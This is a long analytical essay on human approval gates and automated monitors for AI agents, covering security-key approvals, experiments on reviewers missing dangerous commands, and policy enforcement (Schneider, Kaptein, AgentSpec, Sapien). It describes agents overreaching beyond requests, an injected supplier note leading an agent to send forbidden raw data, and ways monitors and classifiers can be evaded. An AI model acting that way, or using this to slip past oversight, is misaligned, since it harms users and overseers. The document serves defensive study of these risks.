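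In 2026, IBM, the login company Auth0 and Yubico, which makes the YubiKey security key, described a scheme that applies the test to AI agents. In IBM's account, a policy engine checks every action an agent proposes and lets routine ones proceed. If the engine classifies an action as high-risk, Auth0's software sends a request through a separate channel to the person with authority over that action, with details such as "Approve $500,000 transfer to Vendor X". For the most serious actions, that person has to tap a YubiKey.

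In TechRadar's *Why human-in-the-loop authorization is essential for securing AI agents*, a Yubico product manager argues that attackers can intercept approvals by text message or phone notification, for example by taking over the person's phone number. Tapping a hardware security key instead produces a signature that is mathematically bound to one approval request, so nobody could reuse it for another request. The tap also leaves a record of whose key approved what.

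These are the companies' claims about products they sell, and neither text includes a test of the scheme. The claim about interception is plausible because it follows from how security keys work. A tap alone can't clearly prove that a specific, verified human authorised the action, although IBM claims it does. That would also require a PIN or fingerprint, and a colleague who had borrowed both the key and the PIN would still pass the check. A typical security key also has no screen, so malware controlling the device that displays the request could show the director a $500 payment and have her sign one for $500,000. A separate channel reduces this risk because the attacker then has to compromise a second device.

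The tap is valuable because a remote attacker can't reach the sensor, so this case for requiring a person doesn't depend on the person's judgment. A more accurate classifier couldn't replace the tap, since an attacker who controlled the server might switch the classifier off or forge its output. Fan's motorised finger couldn't replace it either, because the attacker could trigger the device remotely and the sensor can't distinguish it from a human finger.

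The people who manage the internet's root key faced a version of this problem when the pandemic stopped people from travelling. The domain name system turns names such as example.com into the numerical addresses that computers use, and digital signatures let computers check that the answers are genuine. The chain of signatures begins with the root key. ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates the system, keeps copies of the key in tamper-resistant hardware at two sites, in California and Virginia.

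About four times a year, ICANN holds a public ceremony in which the hardware uses the master key to sign the working keys for the next quarter. The hardware starts only with smartcards from at least three of the seven volunteers assigned to that site. The cards stay on site in locked deposit boxes. The volunteers, who come from different countries and don't work for ICANN, hold the keys to the boxes, so ICANN's staff can't use the master key in the ordinary way without at least three volunteers.

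In April 2020, the volunteers could not travel safely. ICANN moved the ceremony from Virginia to California, where its own staff could attend, and volunteers sent their box keys there in tamper-evident packaging. Employees opened the boxes and used the cards while the volunteers watched by video. To avoid another gathering that year, they signed nine months' worth of working keys instead of three.

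The internet kept working, and nobody had to break into the boxes. The hardware still received its three cards, but it could not detect that everyone in the room now worked for the same organisation. For that day, the separation between actors depended on the packaging, the video stream and the volunteers' earlier willingness to post their keys. The volunteers still had a veto, since they could have refused to post the keys, but they had to use it then rather than at the machine.

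### A person in name only

Critics object that a rule can include a person in the process without giving them any real part in the decision. The table shows what each arrangement requires and what would happen at the moment of action if nobody met that requirement.

| Arrangement | What people must do | If nobody does it |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | Take a real part in the decision | The refusal takes effect, and the applicant can complain later |
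| EU AI Act Article 14(5) | Separately verify a biometric match, two people at least | Depends on the user's software and procedures |
| Directive 3000.09 | Exercise appropriate judgment | Depends on the weapon |
| Minuteman launch centre | Turn two keys together | The launch centre sends no launch command |
| Security key | Touch the sensor | The server refuses the action |
| Root-key hardware | Supply three cards | The hardware signs nothing |

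Machinery enforces the demands in the bottom half of the table because they are physical and simple, such as a touch that a sensor can detect. The legal rules require more of the person, such as thinking about a loan, which no sensor can detect. They mostly rely on a court or regulator to find out afterwards whether she did it.

European regulators have tried to define what a human reviewer must provide. In 2018, the national data protection authorities adopted guidelines on the GDPR that require oversight to be meaningful, not "just a token gesture". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. The AI Act adds that overseers must be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends.

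Courts can apply such a test. In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated after its software flagged them for suspected fraud. Uber argued that its employees had reviewed the cases, but the judges found that their involvement was little more than symbolic and treated the deactivations as automated decisions. In the SCHUFA ruling, the court similarly considered how strongly the lender relies on the score rather than who formally issues the decision.

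Military standards are vaguer. Britain refers to appropriate human oversight, NATO to appropriate levels of judgment and care, and 42 states called for "meaningful human control" in September 2025, according to The Cove. The American government regards the vagueness as deliberate. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* quotes an official 2018 paper that calls "appropriate" a flexible term because no single level of judgment suits every case. This is reasonable up to a point, since a missile defence system with seconds to respond can't wait for the deliberation a planned air strike allows. But a commander can meet a flexible standard by doing very little, and an outsider would struggle to show that he had broken it.

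The ICRC's proposals are easier to check. They would limit the types of target a weapon may attack, how long and over what area it may operate, and the scale of the attack, and would require people to be able to supervise it and switch it off in time. A commander who releases a weapon for ten minutes over an empty stretch of sea has a fair idea of what it will hit. If he releases the same weapon over a city for a week, his decision is hardly about the people it kills. Engineers could also build the limits on time and area into the weapon as deterministic rules, so that the commander's decision stayed meaningful after he stopped watching.

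When the required person approves actions without judging them, the harm depends on why the rule requires a person. An absent-minded tap on a security key still shows that a remote attacker did not act entirely alone. Launch officers who would obey almost any authentic order still prevent any one of them from launching on his own. But an employee whose manager signs whatever the software proposes has not received a human decision, and the signature may make it harder for her to prove that no person made one.

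## Whether people at the gate catch dangerous actions

A reviewer prevents harm only if she refuses dangerous actions, though even one who approves everything may prove that somebody was present. The case for combining human approval with built-in checks rests partly on guesses about how often reviewers refuse such actions. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that clinicians would get 90 per cent of reviewed cases right, and Turan simulated a reviewer who made no mistakes until she tired. Two experiments from August 2026 measured how people respond when an agent asks for approval. In one, they approved 86 per cent of dangerous commands, and in the other, they approved about 40 per cent of actions that went beyond what the user had asked for.

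### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and answered permission prompts as they went. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage. Anthropic compared the testers' answers with the auto mode classifier's decisions on the same commands.

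The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6 per cent), while the classifier blocked 937 (89 per cent). With this many testers, the margin of error for each figure is about two percentage points.

The testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17 per cent early to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. That looks like approval fatigue, but fatigue explains few of the misses, because testers let through about 83 per cent of dangerous commands even near the start. Turan's simulated reviewer still caught 20 per cent when exhausted, more than these testers caught when fresh. Anthropic doesn't say whether the vendor timed the swap at random. If it didn't, the testers who had already clicked through 50 prompts may have been hasty from the start.

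Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and that testers refused 6 that the classifier allowed.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

If the software refuses a command whenever either the tester or the classifier objects, it stops 943 commands, or 89.6 per cent, compared with 89.0 per cent for the classifier alone. All the testers had to answer every prompt in their sessions to stop those six extra commands.

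The testers were worse at catching the dangerous commands that the classifier missed. They refused only 5.2 per cent of these, compared with 14.6 per cent of those it blocked. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116 it missed. Those commands may have looked less dangerous to anybody.

A company could also have a person decide on whatever the classifier flags. If she judged as the testers did, she would stop only 137 of the 937 and release the other 800. A prompt with a warning would presumably get more attention, but a company that lets people overrule its classifier should find out how much more.

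There are reasons to be careful with these numbers. Anthropic sells Claude Code, and it published the study in the announcement that made the classifier the default. The testers weren't working in their own code and lost nothing by approving. Each saw one dangerous prompt, which they had no reason to expect, so the study can't show whether they would have caught a second one after learning about the first. Anthropic gives no false-block rate for the testers or the classifier in this experiment, and a check that refused everything would have scored 100 per cent. That is an unlikely explanation for the classifier's score, because its false-block rate was 0.4 per cent in March, although Anthropic has changed the classifier since.

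Because of these faults, the testers' catch rate of 13.6 per cent could easily be too low an estimate for a developer at work. But a developer would have to catch more than six times as many dangerous commands as the testers did to match the classifier.

Even a poor reviewer can be worth paying for when the possible loss is large. In the earlier example of a $2 review and a $100,000 database, a reviewer who catches 13.6 per cent of harmful actions saves more than she costs, on average, if the chance of losing the database is above about 1 in 6,800. If she sees only the actions the classifier has allowed and catches 5.2 per cent of the harmful ones, the chance must still be above about 1 in 2,600 after the classifier has removed most of the dangerous commands.

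### What users do in their own projects

Anthropic's figures from real use avoid the artificial setting but are harder to interpret. Claude Code users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts, which Anthropic takes as a sign that many click through by reflex. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* quotes an earlier figure of 93 per cent. Neither figure proves that users are careless. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, someone who reads every request and refuses only the dangerous ones will approve 99.9 per cent. Users may well have reasons unrelated to danger for most of the 3 per cent they refuse.

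The same users reject 39 per cent of the agent's plans, so they can evidently say no.

Developers' accounts of their own behaviour are also mixed. Salerno and colleagues asked 107 practitioners about permission requests, and 47.7 per cent said they read them carefully, 33.6 per cent skimmed and 20.6 per cent approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, but 76.6 per cent said they looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, which are the ones that matter most. The people in Anthropic's experiment, however, showed little sign of this extra care.

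By Anthropic's count, 62 per cent of users have at some point either bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. Blockchain News reports that, in a study the company published in February 2026, new Claude Code users approved everything automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions, and that the share rose to more than 40 per cent by the time users had completed 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in roughly 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users.

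Anthropic's summary, reproduced in CFA UK's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)*, says these users let the agent run and intervene only when needed, instead of approving each action. The extra interruptions could mean that they watch closely and know when to step in. They could also be a side effect of the change, since a user who approves each action can correct the agent by refusing and has less need to interrupt it. The figures don't show how many interruptions prevented harm. The study's text, reposted in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), adds that manual approval was the default at the time, so some of the change may be users setting up the product as they prefer.

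To look for actual damage, Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to share data. A model scored each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Deleting rows from a production database scored 7 for severity. Harm of at least 7 that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3 per cent of the manually approved sessions and 2.4 per cent of the auto mode sessions. The rate was higher in manual sessions at every level of severity.

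Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Anyone who follows Anthropic's advice to review high-stakes changes personally puts riskier tasks into the manual group. Sampling could also distort the comparison. If the safety systems flag sessions because the classifier blocked something, those sessions would join the auto mode group without any harm having occurred and lower its percentage. People working on real projects with manual approval switched on did let through actions about as serious as deleting production data, but the comparison can't establish how much of the difference between the groups is due to the classifier.

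### A simulated day with an assistant

Yan studied 113 people who had never worked in software. In early August 2026, they spent about 11 minutes supervising a scripted assistant through one day of email, an airport trip and tidying up afterwards. The assistant proposed 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of them, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other 7 were overreach, such as reading the user's bank transactions to help with a budget nobody had asked for.

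Participants used one of three designs. In the first, every action waited for their approval. In the second, which Yan calls AUTO, a model reviewed the actions first. In the third, they set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and accessing private information.

In the AUTO group, the model could only allow an action or pass it to the participant, so people made every block. The experiment therefore compares three ways of asking people and does not test automatic enforcement. The model allowed 8 actions and escalated 10, including all 7 cases of overreach. If the software had refused every action the model escalated, it would have stopped all the overreach, but also 3 of the 11 required actions.

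Participants blocked 59.6 per cent of the overreach when every action needed their approval, 53.9 per cent in AUTO, and 39.6 per cent with their own rules. After adjustment, the rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less than approval of every action and 14.5 points less than AUTO, but only the first difference remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Participants let nearly all the required actions through in every design.

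The rules did badly mainly because most of them left the decision to the participants. Of the 140 rules that participants wrote, 114 were "ask" rules. These sent 199 of the group's 245 overreach actions back to the participants, who approved 133 of them. The "allow" rules let through another 15, and the "never" rules blocked 31. The table shows how often participants approved each kind of overreach when prompted.

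| Action | Approval of every action | AUTO | Own rules, when the rule said "ask" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
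| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| All seven | 40% | 46% | 67% |

It is unclear why people who had written rules approved more. Some of the strictest participants may have chosen "never" and so received fewer prompts, which would mean more of the answers came from permissive participants. But that can't be the whole reason, because the group blocked less even counting automatic blocks. People may have felt that setting the rules had already protected them. Yan added some participants to this group after random assignment had ended, but the result was similar without them.

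Participants also sometimes went against what they had said before the simulated day about how the assistant should handle similar actions. They approved 24 of the 56 prompts they received for actions to which they had answered "never". They may have had good reasons in the moment, but people can evidently use a prompt to override their earlier limits as well as to apply them.

The AUTO group's results are relevant to the proposal to send only doubtful actions to a person. Its members knew that the assistant would ask about actions it was unsure of, and 7 of the 10 actions it asked about were overreach. They approved 46 per cent of the overreach, slightly more than the people who reviewed all 18 actions did. The difference could be chance, but there is no sign that seeing fewer, more suspicious actions made the AUTO group stricter.

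### Why the two results differ

Differences in what counted as a mistake do not explain the gap between 40 and 86 per cent. The commands in Anthropic's study were clearly dangerous, whereas some participants in Yan's experiment may have been glad of the call to the airport or the travel insurance. But leaving out the airport call widens the gap, because people who had to approve each action then let through 32 per cent of the overreach. Something else must explain why people did so much worse with the more dangerous requests.

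Session length explains little of the difference. Each participant in Yan's experiment made at most 18 decisions, so the fairest comparison is with testers early in their sessions. At that stage, testers approved about 83 per cent of the dangerous commands, only three percentage points below their overall rate.

The frequency of danger is a more plausible explanation. Overreach made up 39 per cent of the requests in Yan's simulated day. For a tester who met the dangerous command after 50 harmless ones, it made up about 2 per cent of her prompts. *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) reports an experiment in which people looked for a tool among overlapping images, a laboratory version of baggage screening. When the share of images containing a target fell from 50 per cent to 1 per cent, the miss rate rose fourfold, according to *Comparing Breast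 Screening Protocols*. The rise from Yan's 40 per cent to Anthropic's 86 is smaller, at a little more than twofold.

Professional screeners have the same weakness, and it gets worse as targets become rarer. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a screening game in which players found 92 per cent of the illegal items that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time, but only 27 per cent of those that appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time. *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search* reports an experiment that kept the total number of targets constant and varied which kind was more common. People missed more of the rarer kind, so boredom in general doesn't explain the effect.

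Looking for an object in a picture differs from reading a command, so the effect may not be the same size. The testers' poor start is also hard to explain this way, because after a few prompts they had had little time to learn that danger was rare, though they may have expected this from earlier work with agents. People can also miss dangerous actions even when these are common. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) gave volunteers 12 requests each, half of them unsafe, and those who saw an ordinary approval prompt let through 55 per cent of the unsafe ones.

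Low stakes probably lowered both groups' results without causing the gap between them. Neither group could lose real money or data, although private messages and bank records are easier to care about than files in a test environment. Rewards help people find rare targets in visual search experiments, but *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that how often a target appeared had a stronger effect. A developer whose own production database was at risk would probably catch more than 13.6 per cent, but the research gives no reason to expect that worry alone would bring her close to 89 per cent.

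People's task when a prompt appeared may matter as much as how often prompts appeared. Yan told participants that their job was to make decisions, as if supervising a new assistant. The testers had a coding task to finish, and the prompts interrupted it. *Are You Sure?* (2026), a study of how 303 people responded to agents that attackers had compromised, lists "task-focused tunneling" among the ways participants failed to notice the deception.

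The testers also didn't know what they were meant to catch, and "anything dangerous" is a very broad category. Yan's participants could compare each action with a short list of errands in plain language. In one experiment in *How did I miss that?*, people looked for specific objects and broader categories of object at the same time. When the categories were the rarer target, people missed 37.5 per cent of them and only 5 per cent of the specific objects.

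Automation bias probably also makes people at the gate more likely to miss dangerous actions. An agent that asks to run a command has in effect recommended it, and a coding agent is usually right. In a 1999 flight simulation by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, people with a highly reliable but imperfect computer aid did worse at monitoring than people without one. They missed events that the aid failed to report and followed wrong advice even when accurate instruments contradicted it. A 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that the bias affects experts as well as novices and that training doesn't prevent it. The bias could also affect someone who reviews requests that a classifier has already screened, since she may assume the classifier caught anything serious.

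The rarity of dangerous actions, a competing task and a vague idea of what counts as dangerous all seem likely to have contributed, but no experiment has yet varied these conditions one at a time for people who supervise agents. All three are normal in everyday programming. In those respects, Anthropic's study resembles ordinary coding more closely than Yan's does, even though its testers were working on somebody else's code.

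### Prompts that show the consequence

Hossain and colleagues tested whether a better prompt would help. In one of their scenarios, a user asks an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals of some invoices. An instruction planted in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name all look normal, so the reviewer can see the problem only if she knows what the file contains and remembers the user's request.

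The experiment had 80 volunteers, 20 for each of four designs. Each design produced 120 decisions on unsafe requests and 120 on harmless ones.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests refused | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 8.3% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the call | 43.3% | 10.0% | 23.4 s |
| Those details, the user's instruction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 12.5% | 38.6 s |
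| The same facts, with the combined effect stated | 24.2% | 14.2% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers the facts. Stating the combined effect may have helped further. The adjusted improvement over the log was 7.9 points, but the plausible range ran from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. Stating the combined effect made no difference when a violation depended on a chain of steps; reviewers approved 7 of 30 such unsafe requests with either design.

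The fuller prompts slowed reviewers down and led them to refuse more harmless requests. Reviewers took about twice as long with the best design as with the plain description, so a team of the same size could handle about half as many requests. Half the requests in the study were unsafe, so these volunteers had good reason to read closely. Hossain and colleagues expect habituation to become the main problem when violations are rare. In Anthropic's study, the danger was already visible in the text of the command, and a clearer explanation would have helped only the testers who stopped to read it.

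The software that produces such an explanation can also act on it. Hossain and colleagues' monitor recorded which files each new file came from, and it correctly flagged 107 of 120 violations without human help. Reviewers who saw accurate statements of the consequences refused 91 of 120 unsafe requests. The comparison is rough because the two tests used different cases, but if the software has already recorded that a file contains data the user forbade it to send, there seems to be little reason to rely on a person to notice. Hossain and colleagues suggest involving people when the monitor lacks the evidence to decide, and telling them what is missing.

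### Planted errors and second reviewers

If reviewers miss dangerous actions because they rarely see any, a company could plant harmless imitations among the real actions. Airports in many countries already do this with baggage screening. The software inserts an image of a gun or a bomb into the X-ray of a real bag, notifies the screener afterwards that it was a test, and records who misses too many.

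In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tested whether planted targets themselves improve detection. Their 102 participants looked for a letter T among shapes like the letter L, and a T appeared in 10 per cent of the searches. Adding searches with planted targets, each followed by feedback, helped people find more of the real targets without raising more false alarms. A further experiment suggested that the planted targets helped by making targets seem more common, and that feedback alone didn't explain the improvement.

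Planted dangers have to resemble the real ones to help people who review agents' actions. When Becker and colleagues had people look for both a T and an O, the benefit for each letter depended on how often it appeared among the planted targets. A reviewer who regularly sees fake requests to delete a production database might therefore become better at catching deletions but not at noticing that an agent is about to send a password file to a stranger. Becker and colleagues also used many planted searches, mixing 50 with 250 real ones. At that rate, a reviewer with 1,000 real requests would have to answer another 200 fake ones.

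Some remedies that software companies might find more convenient have done poorly in visual search. Becker and colleagues list three: making people wait before answering, showing them which parts of the picture they haven't looked at, and filming them. Filming improved detection in general but did not reduce the extra misses that occur when targets are rare. By analogy, an approve button that stays grey for five seconds may annoy users without making them read what they are approving.

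Adding a second reviewer might help, but the evidence conflicts on whether it does when targets are rare. Two people who each catch 13.6 per cent of dangerous commands would together catch about 25 per cent if their mistakes were unrelated. In practice they would probably miss many of the same commands, as the testers and the classifier did.

### Reviewing plans and results

Neither Anthropic nor Yan tested how people respond to a plan that contains a dangerous step. People may reject plans for reasons other than danger, so the high rejection rate for plans doesn't show that people catch more dangerous actions when asked to approve whole plans instead of single commands.

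In experiments, people reviewing larger pieces of agents' work have missed errors. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised agents whose work contained defects that produced no visible error. They ran tests and inspected the output, but didn't produce the one piece of evidence that would have exposed the defect. Their confidence was about the same across tasks, although their success in finding defects varied widely. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes three studies in which people missed errors when using the usual display of an agent's steps. A redesigned display made people more confident, especially when they were wrong.

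Yan's participants likewise reported feeling in control under all three designs, including the one in which they blocked the least. So a company can't learn by asking its reviewers whether they catch dangerous plans. It could instead plant a plan with one bad step, such as deleting a database that customers still use, and count how many reviewers approve it. The count would also show whether reviewers reject so many plans because they notice danger or only because they disagree about how to do the work.

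## Whether a rule can be written before the action it governs

If people miss most dangerous commands, a company has good reason to rely more on built-in checks. But a check can only apply a test that somebody wrote, or a model that somebody trained and instructed, before the agent proposed the action. Wang, Li and Tian doubt that this preparation can go far enough. An agent discovers new sub-goals as it works, so its user can't list every permission it will need. Many decisions also depend on meaning, which a list of forbidden commands can't capture. For example, whether an agent may safely "delete all .tmp files in the project directory" depends on how that project works.

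For a rule to work, somebody must be able to state what counts as a violation, and the check must be able to recognise a violation in time to prevent it. Mathematicians can say a good deal about the timing, but stating the rule is harder.

### What a monitor can enforce

Some monitors, such as firewalls and Anderson's reference monitor, see each step of a program just before it happens and can respond only by halting the program. They remember the steps so far, but they don't know what the program will do next or what it would have done in other circumstances. Schneider proved in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) that such monitors can enforce only safety properties. A safety property is a rule that some bad thing never happens, where any violation can be detected at a definite point in the run.

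A bank's agent with access to a file about a planned merger might be subject to the rule "no email after reading the deal file". To enforce it, the monitor only has to record whether the agent has opened the file. It allows every action until the agent does so, and after that it halts the agent only if it tries to send an email.

This monitor can't enforce the rule "Every request is eventually answered." The agent might still answer no matter how long a customer has waited, so the monitor can never detect a violation. Halting the agent would itself break the rule, because waiting requests would then go unanswered.

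Schneider's precise version treats a run as a finite or infinite sequence of steps, and a policy as a condition on the set of all runs a program could produce. A monitor that can only halt the program needs a test, here called OK, that meets three conditions:

1. The program satisfies the policy exactly when OK(σ) is true for every run σ that it could produce.
2. If OK is false for a finite run τ, it is false for every run that begins with τ.
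3. If OK is false for a run σ, it is already false for some finite opening part of σ.

The monitor observes only one run, so it must be able to check each run separately. It can't allow a violation that a later step might repair, because the program might stop first. It also has to act after a finite number of steps.

The email rule meets all three conditions, but the rule about requests can't meet both the second and the third. If a run counts as failing while a request is unanswered, a later answer can undo the failure, which violates the second condition. If it doesn't count as failing, a run in which the answer never comes has no finite part that fails, which violates the third.

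Adding a one-hour deadline to the rule that requests must be answered makes it a safety property, because a violation can be detected when the hour ends. A monitor that works by halting the agent still can't enforce the rule, because halting the agent doesn't produce an answer. Schneider notes that there are other safety properties such monitors can't enforce.

The rule "the agent's emails reveal nothing about the deal" fails the first condition. Whether an email reveals something depends on whether the agent would have written it differently if the file had been different, and the monitor observes only what actually happened. The bank can instead enforce a stricter rule that bans all email after the agent opens the file, but this also blocks harmless email, such as a message about lunch. Schneider points out that enforcing a stricter rule also enforces any looser rule it implies, but may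 forbid harmless runs.

Most checks on agents refuse a call and let the agent continue. In *More Enforceable Security Policies*, Lujo Bauer, Jay Ligatti and David Walker analysed monitors that can suppress an action without ending the program, or insert actions of their own. These monitors can enforce some rules that are not safety properties.

Suppose an agent may pay a supplier only if it also records the payment in the accounts, in either order. Paying first breaks the rule until the agent records the payment, so a monitor that can only halt the agent would have to forbid paying first. A monitor that can suppress and insert actions could hold the payment back and send it only after the agent records it.

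This helps less with agents than with ordinary programs, because an agent reads the result of each call before it chooses the next. While the monitor holds the payment, it has no confirmation number to give the agent. A monitor could also insert a stock reply to any customer who has waited too long, but it couldn't write the answer the customer needs.

### Rules that depend on earlier steps

The email rule works because the monitor remembers what the agent has done. Kaptein and colleagues build their whole account of governing agents on this kind of memory. They define a policy j as a function

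π_j(A, P, s*, Σ) → a number between 0 and 1

A is the agent's identity, including its registered purpose, and P is its path, the list of steps it has completed. The proposed action is s*. Σ is the organisation's state, a shared record of facts such as which agents have opened which kinds of data. The result is the probability that s* would violate the policy. The same inputs must always give the same result, so that an auditor can reproduce any decision. Ordinary access control is a special case that ignores P and Σ, returning 0 if the agent may take that type of action and 1 if it may not.

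An information barrier is a clear example. Banks keep staff who advise on mergers apart from staff who trade shares, because a trader who knew about a merger could profit from it unfairly. A bank might have an advisory agent and a trading agent on opposite sides of this barrier.

| Proposed step | Check on this step alone | Policy that uses the shared record |
|---|---|---|
| The advisory agent opens the deal file | Allows it, because the agent works on the deal | Returns 0, and the software records that this agent has seen deal data |
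| The advisory agent asks the trading agent for a report on the target company's shares | Allows it, because the agent may delegate work | Returns 1, because an agent that has seen deal data is contacting the trading side |
| The trading agent sends its report | Allows it, because writing reports is its job | The trading agent never receives the request |

Each step is acceptable on its own but the combination is harmful, so a check on each step alone misses the breach. The request could tip off the trading side about the merger, and the report would leave the advisory agent with information from both sides. If the agent asked for the report first and then tried to open the deal file, the policy would allow the request and refuse the file.

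The agent's own path isn't always enough to apply the rule. Suppose the advisory agent has a helper agent read the deal file and summarise it. The advisory agent's path then shows a delegated task, and only the shared record shows that the helper opened the file. Kaptein and colleagues think the helper's access should count against the agent that sent it, but they consider the question of what else should carry over unsolved.

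The barrier is the same kind of safety property as the email rule, and it has the same drawback. It stops the advisory agent from asking the trading side anything, even questions unrelated to the merger.

Ravindran and Deochake (2026), in *ToolGuardian*, tested what happens without rules about combinations of calls. They used 12 scenarios with a single call and 8 with several. In one of their examples, an agent queries a database and then updates a project on GitHub, which could carry private records out of the company. With a full set of hand-coded rules, the software judged all 20 scenarios correctly. Without the rules about combinations, it still judged the 12 single-call scenarios correctly but wrongly allowed 4 of the other 8. The researchers designed the scenarios together with the rules, so the perfect score shows mainly that the code did what they intended. The four failures are better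 evidence, because they show that rules about single calls can miss a forbidden combination even when each rule is correct.

Kaptein and colleagues expect most such policies to be simple yes-or-no tests, such as whether the agent has opened confidential data or gone over a limit. A compliance officer could write these by filling in a template, without programming. Policies that return a probability are harder to justify. A score of 0.7 should mean that 70 per cent of such actions turn out to be violations, but nobody has enough labelled records of agents' work to check this. Kyvvu, a company that sells software of this kind and employs two of the three researchers, treats the scores in its product as measures of severity instead.

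Many low scores can also combine into a high one. Kaptein and colleagues combine policies by calculating the chance that an action violates at least one of them, which is 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)…. If 20 policies each return 0.05, the combined score is 64 per cent. The formula also assumes that the policies are independent, but policies about the same confidential file are unlikely to be. Kaptein and colleagues recommend first running a new policy in a mode that records what it would have done without blocking anything.

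### Rules that a model writes

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a small language for writing rules for agents. Each rule names an event that triggers it, a condition to check and a response. In one example, a user asks an agent to send $100 to Bob, meaning her son, whom she pays regularly, but she may also have a new colleague called Bob. A rule can check every transfer and ask her to confirm it if the recipient isn't a verified family member. She supplies the context once, and the software applies it from then on. Writing rules for every situation takes a lot of work, so researchers have tried having language models write them.

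The researchers first wrote rules by hand for a robot doing household tasks. These rules stopped all the hazardous tasks in the test, and the robot's success rate on safe tasks fell only from 58.6 to 54.3 per cent. The researchers then had o1, an older OpenAI model, write the rules from ten safety guidelines and 25 example cases.

Wang, Li and Tian cite this experiment as evidence that automatic rule-writing falls short. They report that the generated rules had a recall of 70.96 per cent and conclude that nearly 30 per cent of the necessary constraints were missing. But the recall figure comes only from the household tasks, and it is a share of cases rather than of constraints.

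It is also unclear what the recall figure measures. Recall normally means the share of dangerous cases that a check catches. But the *AgentSpec* paper describes a second figure, 95.56 per cent, both as precision (the share of blocked cases that were dangerous) and as the share of risky cases that the rules stopped, which would be recall. Depending on which description is right, the generated rules missed about 29 per cent of dangerous cases or about 4 per cent.

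One generated rule about misplacing lighted candles never checked whether the robot was holding a lighted candle. Another did not classify a kettle full of wine as unsafe to heat. Given a guideline about pouring liquids, o1 wrote a rule that banned all pouring, so the robot couldn't water a plant. The hand-written rule included a list of things that may get wet.

The generated rules caught 87.26 per cent of risky programs in a test of coding agents and prevented traffic violations in 5 of 8 driving scenarios. The coding rules tended to protect only the system files named in the examples, not similar ones. A newer model would probably generalise better, but it would still have to guess what a vague guideline meant. Wang, Poskitt and Sun attribute the ban on pouring largely to such a guideline.

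In *Sapien*, Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe software that has a model write a new policy for each task, after the user makes a request and before the agent starts work. The policy can therefore reflect the request. A permanent rule about sending money must either allow it, which exposes the user to theft even when she only wants a summary of her inbox, or forbid it, which prevents refunds. Policies written for each task can allow payments for a refund and forbid them for a summary.

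The model that writes the policy sees the user's request and the documentation for the agent's tools but no emails or web pages, so an attacker can't influence it by planting instructions there. Suppose the user asks the agent to "refund the person who sent me money last week". The policy requires the agent to list the user's transactions first, then lets it send money only to someone on last week's list, and only the amount shown. Nobody knew the person's name when the model wrote the policy, but the rule can still specify where the name has to come from. This is a good answer to the objection that a user can't foresee every detail of a task.

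Some requests, such as "Do the tasks on my TODO list", give almost no indication in advance of what actions they will require. In this case, Sapien lets the agent fetch the list and leaves a gap in the policy, which the model fills in once the list arrives. For conditions that code can't test, such as whether an email faithfully summarises a document, the policy sends a narrow yes-or-no question to another model.

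Tiffany and colleagues tested these policies by assuming that an attacker had taken full control of the agent. They then looked for any sequence of calls that the policy would allow and the attacker could use to achieve their goal. For comparison, they had a model write a simple list of the tools each task needed. The table gives the results with Gemini 3.8 Flash, a Google model.

| | Short tasks | Long tasks |
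|---|---|---|
| Attacks tested | 949 | 212 |
| Blocked by a list of permitted tools | 86.4% | 32.4% |
| Blocked by Sapien's policies | 93.4% | 64.6% |

The policies had little effect on how much work the agents completed. Across four models, agents finished one to five fewer of the 97 short tasks than they did with no policy, and their success rate on the long tasks stayed within 4 per cent. The main drawback was delay, with an average long task taking 679 seconds instead of 548.

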